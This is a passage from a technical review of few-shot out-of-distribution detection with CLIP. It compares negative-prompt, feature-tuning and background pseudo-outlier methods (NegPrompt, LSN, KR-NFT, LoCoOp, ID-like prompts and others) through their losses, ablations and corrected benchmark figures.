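Much of the training time goes to backpropagating through the text encoder. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by learning to scale and shift the encoder's output vectors instead. In their comparison, this method took 0.25 hours to train, while learning negative prompts took 1.60 hours.

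### Which parts of NegPrompt matter

Li and colleagues varied the weights of the two distance losses, with all ImageNet classes as ID:

| Change | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.01% | 94.81% |
| Without the negative-positive distance loss | 27.06% | 91.55% |
| Weight of that loss raised from 0.1 to 1 | 25.80% | 92.93% |
| Without the negative-negative distance loss | 26.53% | 92.89% |
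| Weight of that loss raised from 0.05 to 1 | 25.65% | 93.31% |

Both losses help, but NegPrompt still works without either one. Even without a loss that keeps "not cat" close to "cat", its average FPR95 is slightly better than LoCoOp's 28.66%. The negative prompts start from the positive prompt, which may keep them close enough to it during a short training run. The loss weights matter little, since doubling either one worsens the result by about half a point or less. Choosing the best weights on the same outlier sets used for the main results therefore gives NegPrompt only a small unfair advantage.

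No test removes the separation loss. The ablations therefore don't show how much NegPrompt gains from the loss whose explanation is the most doubtful.

Training the positive and negative prompts together instead of in two stages raised average FPR95 to 90.07% and lowered ID accuracy to 62.8%, below that of CLIP with a hand-written prompt. Li and colleagues conclude that joint training prevents the positive prompts from learning properly, which leaves the negative prompts without a stable reference. The negative-positive distance loss may contribute, because it pulls the two kinds of prompt towards each other, and the positive prompts can also move when they aren't frozen.

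On three of the four outlier sets, the jointly trained version had an FPR95 of about 96%, slightly worse than random scoring, although its AUROC was between 77% and 83%. This can happen if most ID images score well but at least 5% score below nearly all the outliers. Joint training did work in DualCoOp, which uses a different loss, so the failure may be specific to NegPrompt's loss.

The benefit of a second template is harder to determine. With one template, the average FPR95 was 27.46%. The table compares this with 25.86% for the standard version, although the main results give 23.01%. On every outlier set, the standard version's figures in this table match those for NegPrompt trained on images from only 10% of the classes, but its ID accuracy of 72.1% matches the version trained on all classes (the 10% version has 71.9%). The second template improves FPR95 by 1.6 points if the one-template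 version also trained on 10% of the classes, or by 4.5 points if it trained on all of them.

NegPrompt did worse with ResNet image encoders than with ViT-B/32. Average FPR95 was 27.56% with ViT-B/32, 50.35% with ResNet-101 and 57.19% with ResNet-50. The table has no CoOp or MCM results for the ResNet models, so it also doesn't show whether the negative prompts still help with those encoders.

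## Whether negative prompts carry over to new class names

When a user adds "rabbit" to a list of cat, dog and horse, NegPrompt can make negative prompts for it without any rabbit photos. It puts "rabbit" after each of its two negative templates and runs the results through CLIP's text encoder once. Li and colleagues call their prompts transferable for this reason. But the new prompts may not work well, and test results so far conflict.

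### What a new class needs

A rabbit photo has to match "rabbit" better than it matches any negative prompt, including "not rabbit". Suppose its similarity is 0.30 to "rabbit" and 0.24, 0.22 and 0.20 to "cat", "dog" and "horse". For simplicity, assume one template, with similarities of 0.23, 0.21 and 0.20 to the old negative prompts. If the photo's similarity to "not rabbit" is 0.25, its NegPrompt score at a temperature of 0.01 is 0.989, and the detector accepts it. If that similarity is 0.31, the score drops to 0.269, almost the same as the tiger's 0.267 in the earlier example.

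Training on cat photos directly weakens their match with "not cat". For rabbits, which are not in the training photos, the same effect depends on the template changing the text vector in a similar way whatever class name follows it. Li and colleagues expect this because the templates are generic and CLIP generalises well.

LSN has no shared template for building a negative prompt for a new class. Putting "rabbit" after the context for "not cat" would probably still give a prompt for "not cat", since Nie and colleagues found that the class name hardly mattered in LSN's negative prompts. That prompt would match rabbits well, but "not rabbit" should match them badly. Leaving "rabbit" out of the negative softmax doesn't help either, because a rabbit photo should match "not cat", "not dog" and "not horse" about equally, which is how LSN identifies an outlier.

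### Training on a tenth of the classes

In their open-vocabulary test, Li and colleagues trained NegPrompt on 16 images from each of the first 100 ImageNet classes and then gave it all 1,000 class names. The first 100 classes in ImageNet's standard order, from tench to goose, are all non-mammal animals. The other 900 include about 300 more animals, but most are things like vehicles, furniture and tools. The prompts therefore had to work for many classes that look nothing like the training photos.

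These are the averages over the four usual outlier sets:

| Method | FPR95, all classes | FPR95, 10% of classes | AUROC, all classes | AUROC, 10% of classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 38.94% (corrected) | 45.28% | 91.78% | 89.94% |
| LoCoOp | 28.66% | 37.09% | 93.52% | 91.72% (printed as 90.15%) |
| NegPrompt | 23.01% | 25.86% | 94.81% | 93.76% |

NegPrompt loses the least on both measures. It still does slightly better with a tenth of the classes than LoCoOp does with all of them.

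The printed average AUROC for LoCoOp is too low. Its four individual figures average 91.72%, which reduces NegPrompt's lead in the 10% test from 3.6 percentage points to 2.0. With this correction, LoCoOp loses 1.8 points of AUROC when it trains on fewer classes, the same as CoOp, while NegPrompt loses about 1.1. LoCoOp's corrected decline is still uncertain, because Li and colleagues copied its full-data results from an earlier paper and ran only the 10% version themselves.

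The negative templates seem to carry over better than the positive context. CoOp's FPR95 is 45.28%, worse than the 42.74% MCM gets with a hand-written prompt, though the two used different versions of CLIP. NegPrompt adds negative prompts to CoOp's positive ones, which lowers FPR95 by 19.4 points here, compared with 15.9 when both methods train on all the classes.

NegPrompt's classification accuracy over all 1,000 classes fell by 0.2 points. That loss is surprisingly small given how poorly CoOp's learned context generalised to unseen classes in Zhou and colleagues' tests. The 25.86% figure is slightly uncertain because of the mismatch with the ablation table described earlier.

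Li and colleagues repeated the test on their four splits of ImageNet. They probably trained the prompts on a tenth of each split's ID classes, which would be only three classes for Split-2. If they had instead used prompts trained on the first 100 ImageNet classes, the Split-4 result should have matched full training, because those 100 are Split-4's ID classes. The figures are FPR95, with MaxLogit, which needs no training, for comparison.

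| Split | MaxLogit | CoOp (10%) | LoCoOp (10%) | NegPrompt (10%) | NegPrompt (all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-1: dogs against non-animals | 0.49% | 12.22% | 9.23% | 1.36% | 0.62% |
| Split-2: hunting dogs against other four-legged animals | 8.69% | 74.62% | 52.18% | 19.89% | 7.60% |
| Split-3: common classes against common classes | 34.34% | 46.00% | 59.93% | 26.92% | 22.89% |
| Split-4: first 100 classes against the other 900 | 2.66% | 16.60% | 48.72% | 5.24% | 1.60% |
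| Average | 11.55% | 37.36% | 42.52% | 13.36% | 8.18% |

With new class names, NegPrompt's average AUROC fell 1.5 points, from 97.96% to 96.46%, while CoOp's fell 3.3 points and LoCoOp's fell 6.4. Li and colleagues conclude that negative prompts transfer much better than the other two methods' prompts.

NegPrompt's results are less favorable on FPR95. It accepted 63% more outliers than it did with full training, while CoOp accepted 55% more. NegPrompt still makes far fewer errors than CoOp, as it did with full training. More importantly, MaxLogit now has a better average than NegPrompt on both measures and beats it on three of the four splits. A user with photos of only a few of the classes would have gotten better results by training NegPrompt on Split-3, but worse results on the other three.

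### Seen and unseen classes in one test

Miyai and colleagues object that the ID test images in this experiment come from both classes that NegPrompt trained on and classes it didn't, so the results don't show how well it does on the new classes alone. They also point out that "open-vocabulary" normally means that the training and test classes don't overlap. In industrial anomaly detection, for example, a method trains on one collection of products and has to find defects in another.

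They therefore divide the setting in two:

- **In-class open-vocabulary OOD detection** is the original test. A method trains on some of the ID classes and then receives the names of all of them. Miyai and colleagues compare it with few-shot detection, because it measures how well a method copes when its photos cover only part of the list. They prefer a random choice of training classes and describe the existing benchmark that way, although Li and colleagues took the first 100.
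- **Zero-shot open-vocabulary OOD detection** uses the same kind of training, but all the ID classes in the test are new. Miyai and colleagues recommend choosing them from a different part of ImageNet's class hierarchy, so that the prompts don't train on one breed of dog and face a similar breed in the test.

For a detector trained on cats, dogs and horses, a new list of cat, dog, horse and rabbit would be the in-class test, while a list of tractor, bus and bicycle would be the zero-shot test.

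The objection is right in principle, but the mixing can't have inflated the main result by much. Nine tenths of the ID test images come from unseen classes, and AUROC is an average over ID images, so

$$\text{AUROC} = 0.1\,A_{\text{seen}} + 0.9\,A_{\text{unseen}}$$

where $A_{\text{seen}}$ and $A_{\text{unseen}}$ are the AUROCs for ID images from the two kinds of class. Even if NegPrompt were perfect on the seen classes, an overall AUROC of 93.76% would require at least 93.07% on the unseen ones. The same reasoning gives a weaker guarantee for classes far from the training data. ImageNet has 602 classes that are not animals, and their AUROC must be at least 89.6%, even if every animal photo scores higher than every outlier.

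This calculation doesn't replace the zero-shot test, because the names of the seen classes remain on the list and affect every score. It also doesn't show how well the detector works on any particular new class. The test has 50 photos for each ImageNet class, and a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images rejects 2,500 of the 50,000. Those 2,500 could be every photo of 50 new classes. A user who adds "rabbit" needs the detector to accept rabbits, and a good average over 900 classes can't guarantee that, so results for each class would be more useful.

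### Why a shared prompt failed in LSN

NegPrompt's result is hard to square with LSN's. Nie and colleagues found that one negative context shared by all classes had an FPR95 of 81.27%, although they trained it on every class in the test. If a shared prompt can't handle classes it has seen, it is unlikely to handle new ones. But the two experiments differ in many ways:

| | LSN with a shared context | NegPrompt |
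|---|---|---|
| Loss | A photo should match its own class's negative prompt worst | A photo should match all negative prompts equally |
| Starting point | Random vectors | Copies of the positive context |
| Link to the positive prompts | None | A loss that keeps each negative close to its positive |
| Scoring | Negative prompts alone | Positive and negative prompts together |
| Training images | 128 from each of 100 classes | 16 from each of 1,000 or 100 classes |

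The link to the positive prompts is the only one of the first four that either paper varied. Removing it raised NegPrompt's FPR95 by only about four points, which is much less severe than LSN's failure. Li and colleagues ran this ablation with photos of all the classes, so the link might matter more for new names. The loss for this link needs only text, so training could include the names of classes without photos if the user knew them in advance.

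The explanations based on the loss, the starting point and the scoring are still hypotheses. The loss seems the most likely cause, because only LSN's loss requires a shared context to reverse CLIP's ranking of nouns.

A random start can't be the whole explanation, because LSN's separate contexts also start from random vectors and reach 21.94%. But a shared context could still be harder to train from random vectors than from a copy of the positive context.

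The two figures are hard to compare because they were scored differently. Nie and colleagues did not report how the shared context performs alongside positive prompts, and Li and colleagues did not report how their negatives perform alone. In LSN's full score, the negative prompts have only a fifth of the weight, so good positive prompts might have hidden much of the failure.

A fair experiment would have to change the loss and the score together, because each score suits its own method's loss, and then vary the starting point separately. If NegPrompt's training succeeds completely, a cat photo matches "not cat", "not dog" and "not horse" equally, which is a sign of an outlier under LSN's score. Conversely, the cat photo from the LSN example has similarities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.30 to the same three prompts. Its score under NegPrompt's formula is only 0.333, because two negative prompts match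 it as well as "cat" does.

### Moving the prompts to other datasets

Zhu and colleagues made a larger change to the ID classes. They took models tuned on ImageNet and, without further training, gave them the class names of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and four datasets with closely related classes (foods, car models, pet breeds and bird species). For the CIFAR datasets, the outliers were handwritten digits, house numbers, scenes and textures. For the other four, a random half of the classes served as ID and the rest as outliers.

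This is closer to the zero-shot test that Miyai and colleagues describe, because the whole list of ID classes changes. The table shows FPR95, and the average weights the three columns equally.

| Method | Tuned on ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Four fine-grained sets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | No | 14.28% | 54.54% | 68.72% | 45.84% |
| NegLabel | No | 12.15% | 54.05% | 41.28% | 35.82% |
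| LoCoOp | Yes | 26.36% | 57.03% | 70.24% | 51.21% (printed as 52.21%) |
| NegPrompt | Yes | 29.21% | 63.44% | 68.32% | 53.66% (printed as 54.66%) |
| LAPT | Yes | 17.26% | 57.11% | 46.91% | 40.43% |
| KR-NFT | Yes | 11.41% | 53.24% | 40.33% | 34.99% |

NegLabel adds thousands of ordinary words to the in-distribution class names so that outliers can match those words instead. LAPT tunes separate prompts for in-distribution and out-of-distribution names, using images it collects automatically. KR-NFT (Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning) is Zhu and colleagues' own method.

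On new tasks, NegPrompt did worse than MCM, which is not tuned. NegPrompt accepted twice as many outliers as MCM on CIFAR-10 and did about as well on the fine-grained datasets. LoCoOp also did worse than MCM on average, and LAPT did worse than NegLabel, another untuned method. All three tuned methods had beaten the same untuned methods on ImageNet, the dataset they were tuned on.

The result is strong evidence against assuming that negative prompts transfer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of new class names. CIFAR-10 includes cats, dogs, frogs and trucks, which all have close counterparts in ImageNet, so the experiment doesn't follow Miyai and colleagues' recommendation to keep the training and test classes far apart in meaning. The biggest change is in the photos, which are tiny and blurry.

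A second test kept the ImageNet class names but changed the images to sketches, artistic renditions, unusually difficult photos and ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of ordinary photos. NegPrompt's average FPR95 was 65.30%, better than MCM's 70.84%, but its AUROC was worse, at 75.53% against 79.68%.

NegPrompt had a lower FPR95 than MCM on the original ImageNet photos (37.34% against 43.93%) but a higher one on ImageNet-V2 (63.42% against 55.61%), even though the class names and the general style of the photos stayed the same. New names therefore can't be the only reason for the poor transfer, and the prompts may have fitted the training images too closely.

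NegPrompt's 37.34% on ImageNet comes from Yu and colleagues' tests, not from the original paper, which reports 23.01%. The 37.34% figure also appears in Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, so it probably comes from one set of runs rather than three independent ones. Zhu and colleagues say they took other methods' ImageNet results from earlier papers, and the prompts in their transfer tests may have come from different runs. Their tables also disagree in places, with LoCoOp's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 at 26.36% in the main comparison but 17.35% in a table about computing requirements. A 9-point discrepancy like this could considerably change NegPrompt's gap to MCM on CIFAR-10, which is about 15 points.

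### How KR-NFT limits the damage

Zhu and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to overfitting to the training data and to losing what CLIP learned in pretraining. They support this with heat maps that show which parts of an image contribute to its match with a class name. After tuning with LoCoOp, the background contributed less, as intended, but for unseen classes and styles the object also contributed less. The maps cover only a few images, so the ablations below are better evidence.

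KR-NFT leaves the text encoder and its inputs alone and makes small changes to the vectors that come out. If c is the text vector for a name, the simplest version computes

$$c' = \frac{\alpha \odot c + \beta}{\lVert \alpha \odot c + \beta \rVert}$$

Here α and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Training starts with every entry of α at 1 and every entry of β at 0, so the text vectors initially match CLIP's. The method can transform the vector of any new class name in the same way, just as NegPrompt can put any name after its templates.

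The full method has three further parts. A small network adjusts α and β for each image, in the hope of making them less dependent on the training classes. ID names and negative labels have separate transformations, so training can move the two groups in different directions. Finally, a penalty keeps every transformed vector close to its original:

$$L_{\text{KR}} = \frac{1}{N+M}\sum_{i=1}^{N+M}\left(1 - c_i \cdot c'_i\right)$$

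N is the number of ID names, and M is the number of negative labels, set to 10,000. The loss is zero when tuning has changed nothing. Zhu and colleagues multiply it by 100 and add it to two other losses, one to train the model to classify ID images and one to push background crops of those images away from the ID names. They train on four images per class and go through the data three times.

They added the parts one at a time, measuring FPR95 on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10:

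| Version | ImageNet (trained) | CIFAR-10 (new) |
|---|---|---|
| NegLabel, without tuning | 25.40% | 12.15% |
| Scaling and shifting | 25.02% | 26.08% |
| With adjustment for each image | 25.21% | 20.43% |
| With the penalty for changing the vectors | 25.09% | 11.86% |
| With separate transformations | 22.79% | 11.41% |

Scaling and shifting alone barely improved the result on ImageNet but more than doubled the error on CIFAR-10. The penalty removed nearly all of that increase, which supports the idea that moving the text vectors away from CLIP's originals causes the poor transfer. This result doesn't show whether forgetting or overfitting is responsible, because the penalty limits both.

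Negative prompts showed the same pattern. Zhu and colleagues tuned a negative prompt with about 2,000 learned numbers, so few that all classes must have shared it. Its FPR95 was 24.21% on ImageNet and 27.33% on CIFAR-10. Adjusting the prompt for each image lowered the CIFAR-10 figure only to 25.42% and raised the ImageNet figure to 27.27%. It also increased testing time from 21.5 to 936.1 milliseconds, because the text encoder had to run again for every image. KR-NFT took 21.6 milliseconds.

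The penalty worsens the full method's performance on the trained classes, raising its ImageNet result from 19.08% to 22.79%. A user whose class list will never change would do better to leave the penalty out.

KR-NFT's benefit for new classes is smaller than its main claim suggests. Zhu and colleagues report that it lowers FPR95 on unseen classes by 5.44 percentage points, but that is relative to LAPT, whose results tuning had made worse. Compared with NegLabel, which needs no tuning, the improvement is 0.83 points. On unseen styles, the reported improvement is 16.77 points over LAPT but only 2.13 over NegLabel. Combining KR-NFT with LAPT lowered FPR95 on unseen classes from 40.43% to 36.35%, which is still slightly worse than NegLabel. KR-NFT mostly avoids the harm that tuning does to new classes, and adds little to what CLIP and a list of negative labels can already do.

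### Other ways to keep what CLIP knows

Other recent methods also try to preserve CLIP's original knowledge during tuning, although they learn no negative prompts. GOOD, proposed by Li, Cao and colleagues, penalises a tuned model when its outputs differ from those of unmodified CLIP, with a stronger penalty for images on which CLIP was already confident. With one training image per class, GOOD reduced LoCoOp's average FPR95 on the usual four sets from 34.57% to 31.22%. With 16 images per class, the reduction was only from 29.39% to 28.83%. Preserving CLIP's knowledge seems to matter most when there is little training data, but this comparison used the same 1,000 ID classes throughout, so it did not test new class names.

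Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Similarity*, keep the original vectors and add the tuned ones to them. If $z_0$ and $t_0$ are CLIP's image and text vectors and $z_a$ and $t_a$ the tuned versions, their similarity is

$$S = (z_0 + z_a)\cdot(t_0 + t_a)$$

This equals the sum of four similarities, one for each pairing of an image vector with a text vector. An outlier that matches a class only because of tuning gets a high value from $z_a \cdot t_a$, but probably not from the other three pairings. A new class name would also keep its original text vector, however tuning changed the other one.

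Tamang and colleagues prove that S can be at most 4cos(δ/2), where δ is the larger of the angles by which tuning has moved the image and text vectors. The bound is correct but probably too loose to explain the method's performance. CLIP's similarities are often around 0.3, so four add up to about 1.2. The bound doesn't fall that low until δ reaches about 145 degrees. The bound would be more informative if tuning raised the similarities considerably.

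Some tests that include new class names require the detector to separate the new classes from those used for tuning, rather than accept both as ID. In *OpenworldAUC* (2025), a model tunes its prompts on one set of classes, and a detector then separates images of those classes from images of new ones so that the system can send each group to its own classifier. If cats were in the tuning set and rabbits were not, giving rabbits a lower score than cats counts as a success. But if a user has just added "rabbit" to the ID list, the same low score could lead the detector to reject the rabbits.

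## Making outlier examples from in-distribution images

A photo of a cat usually shows other things too, such as a carpet, a wall or a lawn. None of these is a cat, a dog or a horse, so a detector can use those parts of the photo as examples of outliers. Several methods train prompts on these pseudo-outliers, which require no photos beyond the labelled ID images that LSN and NegPrompt already use. But a carpet looks nothing like a tiger, so a detector that learns to reject carpets may still accept a tiger.

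### LoCoOp: background patches

*LoCoOp* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) addresses a weakness of CoOp. CoOp moves the text vector for "dog" closer to photos of dogs, many of which also show grass. The vector can therefore move closer to grass too, so that a picture of an empty lawn scores too high for "dog". LoCoOp trains the same positive prompts as CoOp but adds a loss to weaken the link between "dog" and grass.

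LoCoOp first needs a vector for each part of an image. CLIP-B/16 divides an image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and normally combines them into a single vector. LoCoOp instead takes the patch vectors from the last attention layer and applies CLIP's own projections to them. It can then compare the resulting 196 vectors with class names without any extra training.

LoCoOp then ranks the class names by how well they match each patch. If the photo's true class is not among the top K names, LoCoOp treats the patch as background. K is 200 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so many similar breeds and species can rank above the true class without the patch being treated as background. The set of background patches changes during training because the prompts change.

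Finally, LoCoOp adds an entropy term to CoOp's loss. With J as the set of background patches and $p_j$ as the softmax probabilities for patch j, training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{CoOp}} - \frac{\lambda}{|J|}\sum_{j \in J} H(p_j), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

The weight λ is 0.25. Entropy is highest when a patch matches every class equally. Suppose a patch of lawn in a cat photo has similarities of 0.20 to "cat", 0.21 to "dog" and 0.22 to "horse". At a temperature of 0.01, the probabilities are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and the entropy is 0.83. The maximum is log 3, or 1.10, so training adjusts the prompts until the lawn no longer matches "horse" best.

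Like NegPrompt's separation loss, this term depends only on differences between similarities, so the lawn may end up matching all three names equally well. Chen, Fang and Xue (2026), in *Intra-Image Mining and Symmetric Maximum Concept Matching for Few Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, correctly object that this is not the same as pushing the background away from the classes. This limitation matters less here than in NegPrompt because MCM gives a low score to any image that matches all the names equally.

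LoCoOp usually comes with a different score, GL-MCM, which adds the highest probability that any single patch gives to any class to the MCM score. These are the average FPR95 figures on the usual four outlier sets, with 16 images per class:

| Prompts | MCM score | GL-MCM score |
|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 36.83% | 30.67% |
| LoCoOp | 33.98% | 28.66% |

Changing the score from MCM to GL-MCM accounts for 6.2 of the 8.2 points between CoOp with MCM and LoCoOp with GL-MCM. The background loss adds only the other 2.0, though it adds 3.1 with one image per class.

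The choice of K matters little unless it is extreme. At K = 0, every patch counts as background, including the cat, and detection gets worse. At K = 980, only about one patch per photo counts, yet LoCoOp still clearly beats CoOp. Training LoCoOp takes about 1.4 times as long as training CoOp.

### Better use of the background

LoCoOp's selection rule relies on CLIP to recognise the object, so it can fail on photos that CLIP classifies badly, as Cai, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They also note that a fixed K doesn't account for how much background each photo has. Their method, Mambo, adds a prompt with no class name that is meant to match backgrounds in general, and takes more patches from photos that the model classifies confidently. With 16 images per class, its average FPR95 was 25.31%, compared with 29.01% for LoCoOp.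 However, the printed loss doesn't include the background prompt, so it is unclear how the prompt learns what background looks like.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background*, object to treating all background patches alike. Grass appears behind dogs much more often than aeroplanes do, so a model is more likely to mistake grass for evidence of a dog. Their method, FoBoR, weights each patch using CLIP's internal attention, which lowered LoCoOp's FPR95 from 30.60% to 28.07%. Adding a second component, which targets parts of the object that resemble another class, such as a husky's wolf-like ears, left FPR95 almost unchanged at 28.16%.

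Sayem and Ibrahim (2025), in *Prompt Optimization Meets Subspace Representation Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keep LoCoOp's patches and entropy loss but add two more losses. Their method, SubCoOp, treats the 16 context vectors as directions that span a small subspace of the 512-dimensional space. If W is the matrix of context vectors and $f_i$ is the vector of patch i, then

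$$L_{\text{ID}} = \sum_{i \notin J} \frac{\lVert f_i - Pf_i \rVert}{\lVert f_i \rVert}, \qquad L_{\text{OOD}} = \sum_{i \in J} \frac{\lVert Pf_i \rVert}{\lVert f_i \rVert}, \qquad P = W(W^\top W)^{-1}W^\top$$

Pf is the part of f that lies inside the subspace. The first loss draws object patches into the subspace, and the second keeps background patches out of it.

It isn't obvious why this should work. The context vectors are inputs to the text encoder, while CLIP compares patches with the encoder's outputs. Both kinds of vector have 512 dimensions, but a direction in one space need not correspond to the same direction in the other. If the directions were unrelated, only about 18% of a patch vector's length would lie inside a 16-dimensional subspace. Background patches would therefore start close to the second loss's target, while object patches would start far from theirs.

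The ablations are consistent with this explanation. They start from SCT, Yu and colleagues' version of LoCoOp, which gives the background loss more weight on photos the model classifies confidently. With 16 images per class, SCT has an FPR95 of 28.23%. The object loss alone lowered this to 26.89%, the background loss alone to 27.33%, and both together to 25.47%.

Comparisons between these papers are less certain than comparisons within each one. With 16 images per class, LoCoOp's average FPR95 is 28.66% in the original paper and 29.01%, 30.02% and 30.60% in the three others, so a lead of a point or two over a copied figure is weak evidence that a method is better.

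Sayem and Ibrahim also ran NegPrompt and got 37.59%, close to Yu and colleagues' result and far from the original one. If the later figures are right, LoCoOp is better than NegPrompt on these sets, although much of the difference comes from LoCoOp's patch score.

### ID-like prompts: the least similar crops

Bai, Han and colleagues (2023), in *ID-like Prompt Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train negative prompts on pseudo-outliers. They cut 256 random crops from each training photo and compare each crop with the hand-written prompt for its class. The 32 most similar crops become in-distribution examples, and the 32 least similar become pseudo-outliers. A pseudo-outlier might contain a paw and a lot of carpet, so it is related to the class without clearly belonging to it.

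The method learns one positive prompt per class and 100 negative prompts, which contain no class names. Let A be the sum of $e^{s/\tau}$ over the positive prompts and B the same sum over the negative prompts. The score is

$$S(x) = \frac{A}{A+B}$$

The main loss for a pseudo-outlier is log S(x), so training directly lowers the score the detector will use. A cross-entropy loss on the ID crops keeps the prompt for their correct class ranked above all others, including the negative prompts. A third loss keeps the negative prompts different from one another.

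Unlike NegPrompt's score, this one adds up the probabilities of all the ID classes, so an image doesn't score lower for resembling two of them. Suppose the fluffy dog from earlier has a similarity of 0.25 to a single negative prompt. At a temperature of 0.01, its score is 0.987, while its highest ID probability is 0.721.

Bai and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 26.08% with four images per class, 12.16 points below LoCoOp. But that average leaves out SUN, and the LoCoOp figure uses the weaker MCM score. The full comparison is much closer:

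| Method, 4 images per class | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoOp, MCM | 29.45% | 33.06% | 41.13% | 44.15% | 36.95% |
| LoCoOp, GL-MCM | 18.49% | 22.85% | 32.38% | 44.72% | 29.61% |
| ID-like prompts | 8.98% | 42.03% | 44.00% | 25.27% | 30.07% |

With one image per class, ID-like prompts do slightly better than LoCoOp with GL-MCM, at 31.78% against 33.52%.

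Bai and colleagues left out SUN because many of its pictures contain ImageNet objects. They checked 400 and judged that 145 belonged to an ID class. If that rate holds for the whole set, a detector that accepts 95% of such pictures would have an FPR95 of at least 34%, even if it rejected every picture without an ID object. LoCoOp's 22.85% would then mean that it rejects many pictures that show an ID object. The criticism of the test set is fair, but it doesn't show that ID-like prompts handle the remaining scenes well.

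### Intra-image mining: patches just outside the object

Running 256 crops through the image encoder is slow, and the least similar crops may be too easy to reject. *Local-Prompt* (2024) addresses the second problem by taking the most class-like patches from the least class-like crops. Chen and colleagues avoid crops by using intra-image mining, which ranks a photo's 196 patches by similarity to the true class. The top 50 serve as ID examples, and only the next 50 serve as pseudo-outliers.

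The method trains 300 negative prompts on the second group. If $\tilde{S}_c$ is the sum of $e^{s/\tau}$ between those 50 patches and prompt c, the loss is

$$L_{\text{neg}} = -\log \frac{\sum_{c \in \text{neg}} \tilde{S}_c}{\sum_{c \in \text{ID}} \tilde{S}_c + \sum_{c \in \text{neg}} \tilde{S}_c}$$

It falls as the patches match the negative prompts better than the class names.

With four images from each of the last 500 ImageNet classes, choosing the middle group improved FPR95 to 27.81%, from 29.31% when all the leftover patches served as pseudo-outliers. But selecting a fixed number of patches can fail on a close-up. If a cat fills 150 of the 196 patches, the pseudo-outliers are probably all parts of the cat, and training teaches the negative prompts to match cats. ID-like prompts have the same weakness because the method always takes 32 crops, whereas LoCoOp's rule doesn't have to select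 any patches.

On all 1,000 classes, intra-image mining has an average FPR95 of 23.17% with four images per class and 21.37% with 16, compared with 31.46% and 28.66% for LoCoOp in the same table. Most of the difference comes from a new score, S-MCM, which adds two terms to MCM. Each term is an average over the 50 strongest matches between patches and class names. The first compares the class names for each patch, with the negative prompts in the denominator, and the second compares the patches for each class name.

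The same trained prompts perform very differently depending on the score. Their FPR95 is 32.9% with GL-MCM, which is worse than LoCoOp's, and 23.0% with S-MCM without the negative prompts. Adding the negative prompts at test time lowers it by another 1.6 points, to 21.4%, but with only 100 ID classes they make the result slightly worse. Chen and colleagues didn't test LoCoOp with S-MCM, which would show how much the training itself adds.

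The method is at least quick to train. It took 26 minutes, compared with 19 for LoCoOp and 275 for Local-Prompt with the same number of passes and batch size.

### AMCN: other classes and borrowed labels

AMCN, from *Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Easwaran and Genest, 2025), uses whole photos of the other classes as pseudo-outliers for each class, much as LSN does, and uses them to set a separate threshold for every class. It also takes labels from other datasets for its negative prompts. Fifty of these prompts combine a learned context with a fixed outside label, and another 50 start from outside labels that training can change.

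The main contrastive loss makes each ID photo match its own class better than the 100 negative prompts. Another loss keeps the changeable labels close to the fixed ones, which stops the changeable labels from drifting towards the ID classes. A final loss is meant to widen the gap between ID and OOD prompts, but the printed formula rewards matches between ID photos and the negative prompts. This works against the main loss, so the formula probably contains a mistake.

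AMCN's average FPR95 is 30.87% with one image per class and 30.56% with eight. Fang and colleagues compare this with 31.09% and 32.32% for SCT, so AMCN's gain is tiny with one image and modest with eight. They also list LoCoOp at 36.09% with eight images, but that is close to its result with MCM. LoCoOp gets 28.20% with GL-MCM, better than AMCN.

The borrowed labels help only a little at the usual threshold. On Textures, with eight images per class, removing the prompts with fixed labels raised FPR95 only from 38.31% to 39.36%, although AUROC fell by five points. AMCN thus gains little over LoCoOp-style training, even though it uses information about possible outliers that LoCoOp does not.

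### Effects on ID accuracy

Backgrounds can help a classifier as well as mislead it. With 16 images per class, LoCoOp classifies 71.7% of ImageNet's validation photos correctly, compared with 72.1% for CoOp. Miyai and colleagues suggest that LoCoOp loses useful clues by ignoring backgrounds, since grass, for example, often helps to identify a dog.

With one image per class, the effect reverses, and LoCoOp scores higher than CoOp, at 66.88% against 66.23%. CoOp has too few examples to learn from, while the background patches give LoCoOp extra training data. CLIP with a hand-written prompt gets 67.01%, and ID-like prompts score highest, at 68.28%. The known loss in accuracy is therefore small, but it was measured on ordinary ImageNet photos, where animals mostly appear in their usual surroundings.

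### Outliers that resemble the known classes

The standard outlier sets suit these methods because the scenes, textures and plants in them also appear in the backgrounds of ImageNet photos. The gains also depend on the type of pseudo-outlier. With GL-MCM and 16 images per class, LoCoOp's loss lowers FPR95 by 5.0 points on SUN and 3.6 on Places, but by only 0.9 on Textures, and raises it by 1.5 on iNaturalist. ID-like prompts do best on iNaturalist and Textures. Bai and colleagues suggest that their crops often contain plants, animals and textures but seldom look like a whole scene.

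They also trained their prompts on real outliers from various sources, which shows how narrow such lessons can be. The figures are FPR95.

| Outliers used in training | Places | SUN | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 10.64% | 22.62% | 75.57% |
| SUN | 24.04% | 11.06% | 88.21% |
| Bird photos | 59.40% | 78.39% | 48.63% |
| Crops of ID photos, 4 per class | 20.81% | 29.53% | 13.55% |

Training on scenes helped the detector with other scenes but left it almost useless on textures. The crops gave good results on all three test sets, so they cover more kinds of outlier than any one of these collections. Bai and colleagues present the method as a way to tell wolves from dogs, but none of the test sets consists of animals or objects that closely resemble an ID class.

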